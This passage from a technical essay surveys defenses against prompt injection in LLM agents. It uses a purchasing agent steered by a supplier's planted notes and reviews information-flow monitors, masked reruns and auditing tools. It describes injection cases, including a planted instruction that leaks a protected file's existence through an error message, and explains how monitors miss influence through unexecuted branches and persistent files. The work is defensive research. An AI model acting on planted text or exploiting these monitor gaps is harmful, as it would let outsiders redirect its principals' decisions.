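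Checking a limit on the amount of influence also requires comparing runs. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2012) classifies several such limits for deterministic programs. A fixed limit based on min-entropy, which for equally likely inputs amounts to counting outcomes, is a k-safety property. If a note may have at most 1 bit of influence, three runs that end in three different orders show that it has more. With a limit based on Shannon's average measure, no finite set of runs can show a violation when the number of possible inputs is unlimited, because further inputs that all lead to the same outcome could bring the average back down.

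| Rule for the purchasing agent | Runs needed to show a violation | Can a monitor enforce exactly this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No order above $10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| No order more than 5% above the lowest quote | 1 | Yes, if it receives the quotes |
| D's note never changes the order | 2 | No |
| Task-irrelevant text never changes the order | 2 | No |
| D's note has at most 1 bit of influence | 3 | No |

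Schneider's theorem rules out exact enforcement of rules that depend on what the agent would have done with different data, but it doesn't rule out every check on decisions. For example, a monitor can enforce the 5% rule, even though that rule concerns the quality of a decision.

### Enforcing a stricter rule instead

A monitor can still prevent influence by enforcing a rule that forbids more than necessary. Schneider points out that monitors meant to stop information flow work this way, enforcing a policy that prevents all such flow but also forbids some behavior that causes none.

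For the purchasing agent, the stricter rule could be "no order after reading untrusted text". It has the same form as "no message after reading a file", so one run is enough to check it. FIDES's requirement that consequential calls come from a trusted context is a rule of this type. The stricter rule also rejects harmless programs, such as this one:

```
if "urgent" in supplier_note:
    order(supplier="A", amount=9000)
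else:
    order(supplier="A", amount=9000)
```

The note doesn't affect the purchase here, but the monitor blocks it because the program has read the note. The result can also depend on the order of steps. Suppose an employee writes "buy the part from A, and summarize this week's notes for me". The monitor allows both tasks if the agent buys the part before reading the notes, but blocks the purchase if the agent reads the notes first.

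In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a label spreads to output that doesn't use the labeled input. They examined calls to language models in open-source programs, where the program inserts data such as a document or a user's query into a prompt. Between 12% and 14% of the inserted items didn't reach the output, because the model ignored them, couldn't use them or refused the request. So the cautious assumption that every input affects the output was right for most items in these programs.

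Their tool, also called Sightline, tries to identify the exceptions from the model's attention weights. When they set it to miss about 1% of the inputs that did reach the output, it correctly cleared 44% to 66% of those that didn't. In one agent with integrity labels, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. But the 1% is an average over calls similar to those Xu and colleagues used for calibration. A supplier who keeps rewording a note until Sightline misses it would produce a different kind of call, which the guarantee wouldn't cover.

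### The branch that didn't run

Even a strict rule can fail if the monitor updates its labels carelessly. Here x is untrusted, for example the answer to whether D's note contains "urgent":

```
1  y = True
2  z = True
3  if x:  y = False
4  if y:  z = False
```

Suppose the monitor labels a variable U (untrusted) whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. The context label goes back to T (trusted) when the branch ends.

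| After line | If x is true | If x is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | y and z are true and labeled T | y and z are true and labeled T |
| 3 | y is false and labeled U | The branch didn't run, so y is still true and labeled T |
| 4 | The branch didn't run, so z is still true and labeled T | z is false and labeled T |

At the end, z always equals x, but its label is T in both runs. If the program then orders from D when z is true and from A otherwise, both orders pass a check that requires trusted data. The monitor misses x's influence on z because it processes only the branches that run, and in each run the evidence of that influence is in a branch the program skipped.

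Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, proposed a remedy that needs no analysis of the skipped branch. Their work protects secrets, but for integrity the rule, which became known as *no-sensitive-upgrade*, is that a program may not change a trusted variable inside a branch that depends on untrusted data. Under this rule, the program stops at line 3 if x is true and finishes with z false if x is false. z is therefore false whenever the program finishes, and x can only determine whether it does.

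Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues object that this stops a program even if it never uses the changed variable again. They say the problem arises because a monitor can observe only the executed run, so it has to approximate. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, propose a less strict version. The program may change y, but the monitor marks y as "partially leaked" and stops the program if it later uses y in a way that could reveal x. In the example, that happens at line 4.

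### Does labeling the whole conversation avoid this?

A runtime check can enforce rules on decisions within one conversation, provided that the label changes from trusted to untrusted at the same point whatever the untrusted text contains. After the agent reads D's note, every later decision carries the untrusted label U, whether or not the note was urgent, so no decision can keep a trusted label just because some branch didn't run. FIDES meets this condition by choosing whether to open the note while the context is still trusted.

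The problem can come back through files that outlast the conversation. Suppose the company starts a new conversation every day, and each file takes the label of the conversation that last changed it. Two trusted files, `a_available` and `use_d`, both contain "yes" at the start of the week.

- On Monday, the agent reads D's note. If the note is urgent, the agent changes `a_available` to "no".
- On Tuesday, the agent reads `a_available`. If it contains "yes", the agent changes `use_d` to "no".
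- On Wednesday, the agent reads `use_d` and orders from D if it contains "yes", or from A if it contains "no".

This is the four-line program from the table, spread over three days. If the note is urgent, Monday's change gives `a_available` the label U, so Tuesday's conversation becomes untrusted but changes nothing. On Wednesday, `use_d` still contains "yes" with its original trusted label, and the agent orders from D. Without an urgent note, nothing changes on Monday, Tuesday's conversation stays trusted and changes `use_d`, and the agent orders from A. In both cases, the order comes from a trusted conversation.

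In a floating-label system, a computation's label rises as it reads data, much as a conversation's label does. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014) found in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* that also letting the labels on stored data change can open a high-capacity hidden channel, unless the designers handle those changes carefully.

The company can close the gap by refusing Monday's change, under a rule that an untrusted conversation can't alter a trusted file. Then, whatever D wrote, `a_available` contains "yes" on Tuesday and the agent orders from A on Wednesday. Biba's low-water mark policy has the same restriction.

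### Running the agent more than once

Schneider's theorem limits mechanisms that have only one run to work with, so another approach is to supply more runs. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed this in 2010. Their method executes a program once for each security level and controls what each copy may read and write. For the purchasing agent, it would work like this:

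1. The trusted copy receives the company's instructions, the endorsed prices and a blank page in place of each note.
2. The untrusted copy receives everything, including the real notes.
3. Only the trusted copy can place orders. The untrusted copy can produce untrusted output, such as a summary of the notes for an employee.

If the agent runs the four-line program, the trusted copy gets a blank note and orders from A. D can't change that by rewriting its note, because the copy that orders never receives it. The program with two identical branches, whose order the monitor refused, also works now. Barthe, Crespo and colleagues explain in *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation* that the method makes every program noninterfering and preserves the behavior of those that already were. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, call the second property transparency.

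A program that does depend on untrusted data keeps running, but its behavior changes. If D's note truthfully reports a safety defect in A's part, the trusted copy orders the defective part anyway. A monitor would at least have stopped the program and given an employee a reason to investigate.

Secure multi-execution also works well with a model that chooses its words at random. The ordering copy never receives the note, so the note can't change even the probability of an order from D. The theorem by Garby and colleagues requires a deterministic model.

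### Rerunning the agent with inputs masked

Some newer defenses use extra runs to find out why an agent chose an action. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes two of them. AgentSentry reruns the agent from the points where tools returned data, to find where outside text took control of the agent, and removes that text from the context. CausalArmor removes one piece of the input at a time to estimate whether the user's request or the untrusted text did more to cause a privileged action. It cleans the untrusted text only if that text's influence dominates.

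The purchasing company could use a simpler version that reruns each decision with D's note masked and places the order only if both runs pick the same supplier. If the model is deterministic, every order placed is one the masked run would have placed, so D's note can block an order but can't redirect it to a different supplier.

Randomness makes the comparison much less reliable. Suppose the agent picks A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time, whatever the note contains. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, so the company would needlessly hold up nearly one order in five. If a note raised D's share from 10% to 30%, the company would need roughly 60 runs with the note and 60 without it to have a good chance of noticing. That comes to 2,400 runs for 20 orders. The company can overpay by at most $18,000 a year, so the test would cost more than it could save if each run cost more than $7.50.

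Masking one input also fails when another input contains the same claim. If D says in both its note and its quote that A is out of stock, removing the note may change nothing. Xu and colleagues tested this with duplicated content. They measured how often each method scored an input that the output had used above one it hadn't, so guessing would get 50%. Removing one input at a time got 54% to 69% across their models, while Sightline got 99% to 100%. The company could instead mask every combination of the four suppliers' notes, but that takes 16 runs per order, including the original run with nothing masked.

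The company can safely rerun a single decision, because it can save the quotes, give both runs the same copies and stop each run before it places an order. Longer tasks are harder to rerun, because some actions can't be repeated. Suppose the agent asks supplier B for a discount in the masked run, but didn't in the original run. If the company sends the request, the test affects the outside world. If it makes up B's reply, the rest of the run depends on a reply that B never gave.

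### What a refusal gives away

Untrusted data can still prevent an action when monitors and masked reruns are in use. A note can cause a refusal by making a masked rerun disagree with the original run, or it can persuade the agent not to act, as Xiao's false warnings did, without any refusal. A refusal can also reveal information.

Chinaei gives the example of an agent that reads a planted instruction to open a protected password file. The permission system refuses, but the error reads "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. Following the planted text, the agent then emails that fact to the attacker. A system that only labels the data that tools return has nothing to track, because the agent never read the protected file.

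D could use the same trick on the purchasing company. Its note might ask the agent to open the contract with supplier E and report any error. If the agent reported "Permission denied", D would learn that the company is dealing with a competitor. An attacker who tried many file names could work out which files the company has and which it restricts. To prevent this, the company could return the same error for missing and forbidden files, or give the error the same confidentiality label as the file.

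Chinaei's defense, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), sits between the agent and its tools. It builds a graph of tool calls, the data they returned and the calls it refused. ARM links each refused call to the agent's next call and blocks any call it can trace back through such a link, including the email in the example.

The link is a guess based on timing, because nothing outside the model shows whether the refusal influenced the next call. Chinaei accepts that ARM will block some harmless calls and can miss a leak that takes several steps. The algorithm as printed also counts a call blocked for following a refusal as a new refusal, so ARM would block the next call too, and so on. The prototype presumably applies the rule more narrowly, since otherwise it couldn't miss those multi-step leaks.

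The evidence for ARM is thin. Chinaei tested it on three hand-built attacks, one for each feature that a simpler baseline lacked. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, and the baseline blocked none. The test doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal for a rule that treats anything that follows a refusal as suspect.

### Looking for influence afterwards

A company that can't prevent every improper influence may still be able to find it in its records. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built an auditor called NeuroTaint for this purpose. It examines a finished run in several steps:

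1. It builds a graph from the log that connects each untrusted source, such as a web page or an email, to later tool calls. The graph also covers data that the agent stored in memory and retrieved in another session.
2. For each sensitive call, such as sending an email or running code, it looks for text from the source in the call's arguments. It checks for a unique marker that it planted in the source, for partial copies, and for passages with a similar meaning.
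3. If it finds no such text, it looks for an implicit flow. It gives a language model the agent's history and a second version in which a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source.
4. It asks the model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

In the last two steps, a model predicts what a masked rerun would have done. This takes less compute than a rerun and doesn't repeat any actions, but the prediction can be wrong. The model also outputs a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues caution against reading as a calibrated probability.

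They tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data is supposed to influence a sensitive call in half of the scenarios and not in the other half. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and each scenario ran five times, with a majority vote deciding the result. The researchers compared NeuroTaint with a detector based on FIDES:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-based detector |
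|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with influence that it found | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 |
| False alarms in the other scenarios | 16 of 200 | 106 of 200 |
| Implicit cases that it found | 37 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms | 0.928 | 0.522 |

NeuroTaint's result on the implicit cases is encouraging, because those calls contain no text from the source. Most of its 13 misses came from text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or stored and retrieved later.

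The comparison with FIDES is less informative. FIDES is designed to block calls from an untrusted context, and its conversation label would cover an implicit flow without identifying the cause. The FIDES-based detector also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests that it fits those four poorly. The detectors performed almost equally well on two older benchmarks that label actions as safe or unsafe.

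The TaintBench labels record what each scenario was meant to cause, which may differ from what happened in a given run. This matters with stronger models. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint found only 55% of the intended cases. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model often ignored the planted text before it reached a sensitive call, so some of the "missed" cases may have involved no influence.

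The audit adds about a quarter of a second per unit of execution, so the purchasing company could run it on every order. It might show that D's note had determined 15 of the last 20 orders, and the company could then cancel the latest order or stop giving the agent D's notes. But NeuroTaint tests one source at a time. If D made the same claim in both the note and the quote, NeuroTaint might predict for each that the agent would have ordered from D without it.

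## What stricter rules cost in completed tasks

If a company can't tell which orders a supplier's note influenced, it can refuse every order the note might have influenced. This stops the note from steering purchases, but it also blocks legitimate ones. How much work the company loses depends mainly on whether its agents must read outsiders' data to decide what to do.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

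Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, describe a task by the user's request, the available tools and a set D of situations, meaning the different contents that the stored data might have. Let solve(d) be all the sequences of tool calls, each ending in a reply to the user, that complete the task in situation d. A task is *data-independent* if

```
some single sequence belongs to solve(d) for every d in D
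```

and *data-dependent* if no sequence does.

The task "Send my three latest emails to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent. The same two calls work whatever the emails contain, because the second call can refer to them by a variable's name. "Book this hotel if its rating is above 4" is data-dependent, because the rating determines whether the agent should make the booking call at all.

A strict ban on untrusted influence rules out many data-dependent tasks. Noninterference requires the agent to make the same consequential calls in all situations that share the same trusted data and differ only in what outsiders wrote. If no single set of calls is right for all of these situations, the agent must fail in at least one, however capable its model is. The hotel task fails in this way if the rating comes from a public review site, but not if it comes from the company's own travel department,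 even though the task is still data-dependent.

Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks by hand. In 26, the agent only needs to pass data along. Another 51 are data-independent but need an isolated model to read something, such as an email to be summarized. The remaining 20 are data-dependent. They make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks.

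"Buy from the best supplier" counts as data-independent in this scheme if an isolated model selects the supplier, because the agent makes the same calls every time. But D's note can still change which supplier gets the order.

The policies in the AgentDojo tests would have allowed that order. For payments and bookings, Costa and colleagues checked whether the agent had decided on the call in a trusted context, but ignored the labels of the arguments. Their results therefore measure the tasks lost by protecting the choice of call, but not those lost by also protecting arguments such as the supplier. A rule that also required trusted arguments would block some of the 51 tasks that rely on an isolated model. The number depends on how often the model's answer fills an important argument, such as a payee, rather than only the text of a message.

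### Completion rates with FIDES

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with no attacks, both with and without policy checks. The basic agent puts everything it reads into the conversation, while FIDES hides untrusted data in variables. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and the last two columns weight each area by its number of tasks.

| Agent | Office, o1 | Travel, o1 | Banking, o1 | Slack, o1 | All tasks, o1 | All tasks, GPT-4o |
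|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 81 | 82 |
| Basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 45 | 41 |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78 | 61 |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 62 | 52 |

These results are from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced both models, but they still help separate the effect of hiding the data from the effect of the checks. With GPT-4o, hiding the data lowered task completion by 21 percentage points, and the checks lowered it by another 9. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, hiding the data lowered it by only 3 points, but the checks lowered it by 16. A better model can learn to work with variables, but the checks still block forbidden calls. They probably had a larger effect on o1 because it could otherwise have finished more of the tasks they blocked.

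Many of the blocked banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. An attacker could exploit an agent that follows any payment instructions it finds in a file, so the refusals were intended.

Some of the completed tasks deserve less credit. In one, the user asked what a New Year's gift had cost. The agent couldn't read the payment descriptions, but it guessed correctly because only one payment was dated January 1. In another, the agent had to add a user to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. It counted the hidden variables in each channel without reading any messages. The policy permitted that, but anyone able to post messages could have changed which channel had the fewest.

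### Over-tainting

The basic agent fails so many tasks because of *over-tainting*, also called label creep. Once an untrusted page enters the conversation, every later action counts as influenced by it, including actions that would have been the same without the page. If the purchasing agent reads D's note, it can't pay the electricity bill later in the same conversation.

In tests by Cai and colleagues, the FIDES-based detector raised 106 false alarms. Of these, 94 came from a group of 140 scenarios in which an agent encountered untrusted data that was not supposed to influence any sensitive call.

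The problem grows with the length of the task. Figures from Xu and colleagues suggest that an input to a single model call has about a 13% chance of not reaching the output. Suppose a program chains ten such calls, each receiving only the previous call's output, and the chances are independent. The data would reach the final output about 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰), but its label would reach it every time.

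Ordinary software had a similar problem. In 2008, King, Hicks and colleagues, in *Implicit Flows*, ran a checker for secret leaks on six pieces of security-critical Java code, three for logging in to a server and three for cryptography. It raised 887 alarms:

| | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flows | 145 | 725 |

A checker that ignored implicit flows would have raised no false alarms but missed 89% of the real leaks, while one that included them was wrong 82% of the time.

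Most of the false alarms were about possible crashes. If a program crashes after testing a secret, the crash can reveal the result of the test. Almost any line of Java might crash, and the checker often couldn't prove that a particular line wouldn't. About 85% of the alarms about such errors were false, compared with 30% for ordinary "if" statements. A better analysis of which lines can crash could have removed many of these false alarms. False alarms about an agent would be harder to remove, because any sentence in its conversation might influence the next call.

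King and colleagues also looked at a voting system that other researchers had written in a language with this kind of checker. Its roughly 13,000 lines contained 568 empty error handlers, and in 429 of them the programmers had named the error "imposs", for impossible. They had written these handlers mainly to satisfy the checker. A programmer can deal with a false alarm once, before releasing the software, but someone using an agent may get the same one every day.

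### Trying to label less

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, try to reduce over-tainting by finding out which parts of the conversation matter for the next step:

1. A screener picks the relevant parts. It is either a second language model or a small network that uses attention scores.
2. The system combines the labels of those parts.
3. It masks everything in the conversation with a more restrictive label than the combined one.
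4. The agent's model chooses the next call from what remains.
5. If the combined label violates the policy for that call, the system asks the user.

If the screener wrongly leaves out D's note, the agent proceeds without it. This mistake may make the task fail, but it doesn't let the note's text into that step. The note might still influence which parts the screener picks, and therefore whether the order goes ahead.

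In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention screener. The paper's abstract reports a 2% loss, but that figure is for tasks under attack, when the undefended agent also does worse. On Slack tasks, RTBAS completed 22% with the language-model screener and 33% with the attention screener, because many of these tasks require acting on website content. The tests skipped every call that needed a user's approval, so some of these tasks could have been completed if a real user had approved the calls. On banking tasks, both screeners roughly doubled the running time and the price.

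Dividing the work among several agents can also help. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks under different arrangements of agents. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when agents that shared data had direct links, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But even the best arrangement couldn't stop the spread. More agents also mean more links to monitor, up to 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20. The simulation used no language model, and its "utility loss" is the share of tool calls that involve sensitive data, so these results don't show how many tasks would fail.

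The purchasing company could have one agent read the notes and another place the orders. The ordering agent would stay trusted as long as it learned nothing from the reading agent, but then reading the notes would not help the company. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents may be unusable without safe, automatic rules for doing so.

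### Newer results

Kolluri and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo with the same policies as the FIDES study. They counted how many tasks each agent completed with a given number of human approvals. An approval could cover either one call or, in Prudentia, a piece of untrusted data. These are their results for GPT-5:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | With at most one per task | With no limit | Total approvals in completed tasks |
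|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On this benchmark, Prudentia completed as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with no limit, so a company could have enforced the rule and still matched an unprotected basic agent. Part of Prudentia's advantage may come from its extra planning step, which a company could also give to an unprotected agent. Prudentia scored about 7 points lower with no approvals than it did with no limit.

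Prudentia gives the model the policies and requires it to plan before opening untrusted data. This works only if the model is capable enough. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of the tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, Prudentia also used about 22 times as many input tokens as the basic agent with labels and cost ten times as much, though still only about 4 cents per task.

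Rules can even increase completion when an agent is under attack. WASP tests agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. With o4-mini, the basic agent completed 36.1% of its Reddit tasks, while Prudentia completed 63.9% and needed no approvals. The planted text often distracted the basic agent, but Prudentia kept it hidden. But all the WASP tasks are data-independent, so they suit Prudentia particularly well.

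*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) reports that FLOWSEAL, a system for protecting secrets, completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% completed by the best of five prompt-based defenses. FLOWSEAL checks what an agent writes or shares against the owner's private records, and isn't meant to stop an outsider from steering a purchase. The reduction was larger for COBRA, which limits what each branch of a plan may do. It completed about a quarter fewer computer tasks than an ordinary agent with the same model.

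### Asking a person

Systems with strict rules usually ask a person when a rule blocks a call. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how much the rules hinder agents, because they compared a protected agent without human help to an unprotected one that could act freely. Real products often make unprotected agents ask before each consequential action. Compared with those products, labels reduce how often the agent has to ask. With GPT-5, the basic agent asked about three times for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia asked about once for every 11.

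Prudentia asks the user for fewer endorsements mainly because it avoids opening untrusted data unnecessarily and asks the user to endorse documents rather than single calls. It can also open untrusted text without an endorsement when the agent has no consequential calls left to make. This happened in a task where the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password.

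In 37 test cases involving private data, RTBAS with the language-model screener prompted the user unnecessarily in 8%, compared with 30% for a system that prompted before every call. But in 11% of the cases, RTBAS hid private data that the task needed when it should have prompted the user.

Fewer approval requests should help if people stop reading them carefully when they get too many. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on security fatigue and on doctors' responses to software alerts, but they didn't test this. Their approvals were hypothetical, and they assumed a person would approve every call in a successfully completed task.

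Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts is weak evidence of fatigue. Users who read every prompt carefully would also accept 93% if 93% of the actions were fine. A better test would be to plant prompts for harmful actions among the ordinary ones and measure whether users catch fewer of them as the number of prompts rises.

### What vendors have deployed

By mid-2026, Microsoft had put information-flow control into several products, mostly as an option. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three of them:

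- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support that users must switch on. It covers selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server and none from other servers.
- GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results if the client asks for them. It labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted.
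- Microsoft Agent Framework lets developers turn on policy checks and variable hiding in an agent's configuration. A violation either blocks the call or sends it to a person.

The labels from GitHub's server are coarse. If an employee saved D's note in a private repository, the server would label it trusted. Microsoft offers an open-source gateway that allows more precise labels, but for each tool, a developer has to describe the output, write a function that carries labels through the tool, and choose or write a policy.

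Microsoft also suggests deriving simple policies from the MCP marks. For example, a policy could always allow a read-only tool that deals with no outside entities and always require review for a destructive one. This takes less work, but the marks can't distinguish one order from another. The products from AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier rely on rules, sandboxes and classifiers rather than labels of this kind.

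### Which costs can fall

Better models should reduce the losses from clumsy planning. In one Slack task, FIDES listed all the channels even though the user had named the right one. The list was untrusted, so the agent could no longer finish the task. Mistakes like this explain part of the gap between GPT-4o and later models.

Better labels would help where the system marks data as untrusted but the company has good reason to trust it. In one AgentDojo task, the user needed a link to reset a password, and the mailbox held emails from both the real service and an impostor. FIDES failed because its labels didn't distinguish the two senders. A label based on an authenticated address would have solved this. Methods such as Sightline, which remove labels from data the model didn't use, could let agents complete other tasks, although they sometimes remove a label by mistake.

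No model or labeling method can make a task possible under the ban if the right outcome depends on what an outsider says. If the company buys from A unless A is out of stock, and only A knows its stock, someone has to believe A or check. The company can endorse A's stock figure, base the decision on an isolated model's short answer, or ask an employee, but each option either relaxes the ban or gives part of the work back to a person.

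In AgentDojo, this affects at most the 20 data-dependent tasks. An agent that completed all the others would score 79%, so Prudentia's 72.7% with GPT-5 may be fairly close to the highest score possible under the rule. The actual limit is higher than 79%, because agents can complete some data-dependent tasks without a consequential call. For a purchasing agent, the share of tasks affected could be far higher, since comparing suppliers' offers is most of the job.

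### A measurement that would settle it

To decide whether strict rules are worthwhile, researchers would need to run the same current model under each kind of check, including one that requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted context, on tasks sampled from a company's real records rather than a benchmark. For each check, they would count completed tasks and approval requests, and add up the money lost to steered choices. Real employees would answer the requests, and the researchers would plant some harmful ones among them.

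For the purchasing company, two of the resulting numbers would matter most. Suppose a strict rule sends all 20 orders to an employee, who needs 15 minutes for each at $60 an hour. That costs $300 a year. If D's notes would otherwise win an order with probability p, and the employee catches a fraction c of those orders, the company saves

```
$18,000 × p × c     per year
```

The rule pays for itself if p × c, the rate at which notes work times the share of bad orders the employee catches, is more than about 1.7%. If notes work 5% of the time, an employee who catches half of the bad orders saves the company $450, which is more than the $300 that checking costs. An employee who approves nearly everything without reading it saves almost nothing, and the company still pays the $300.
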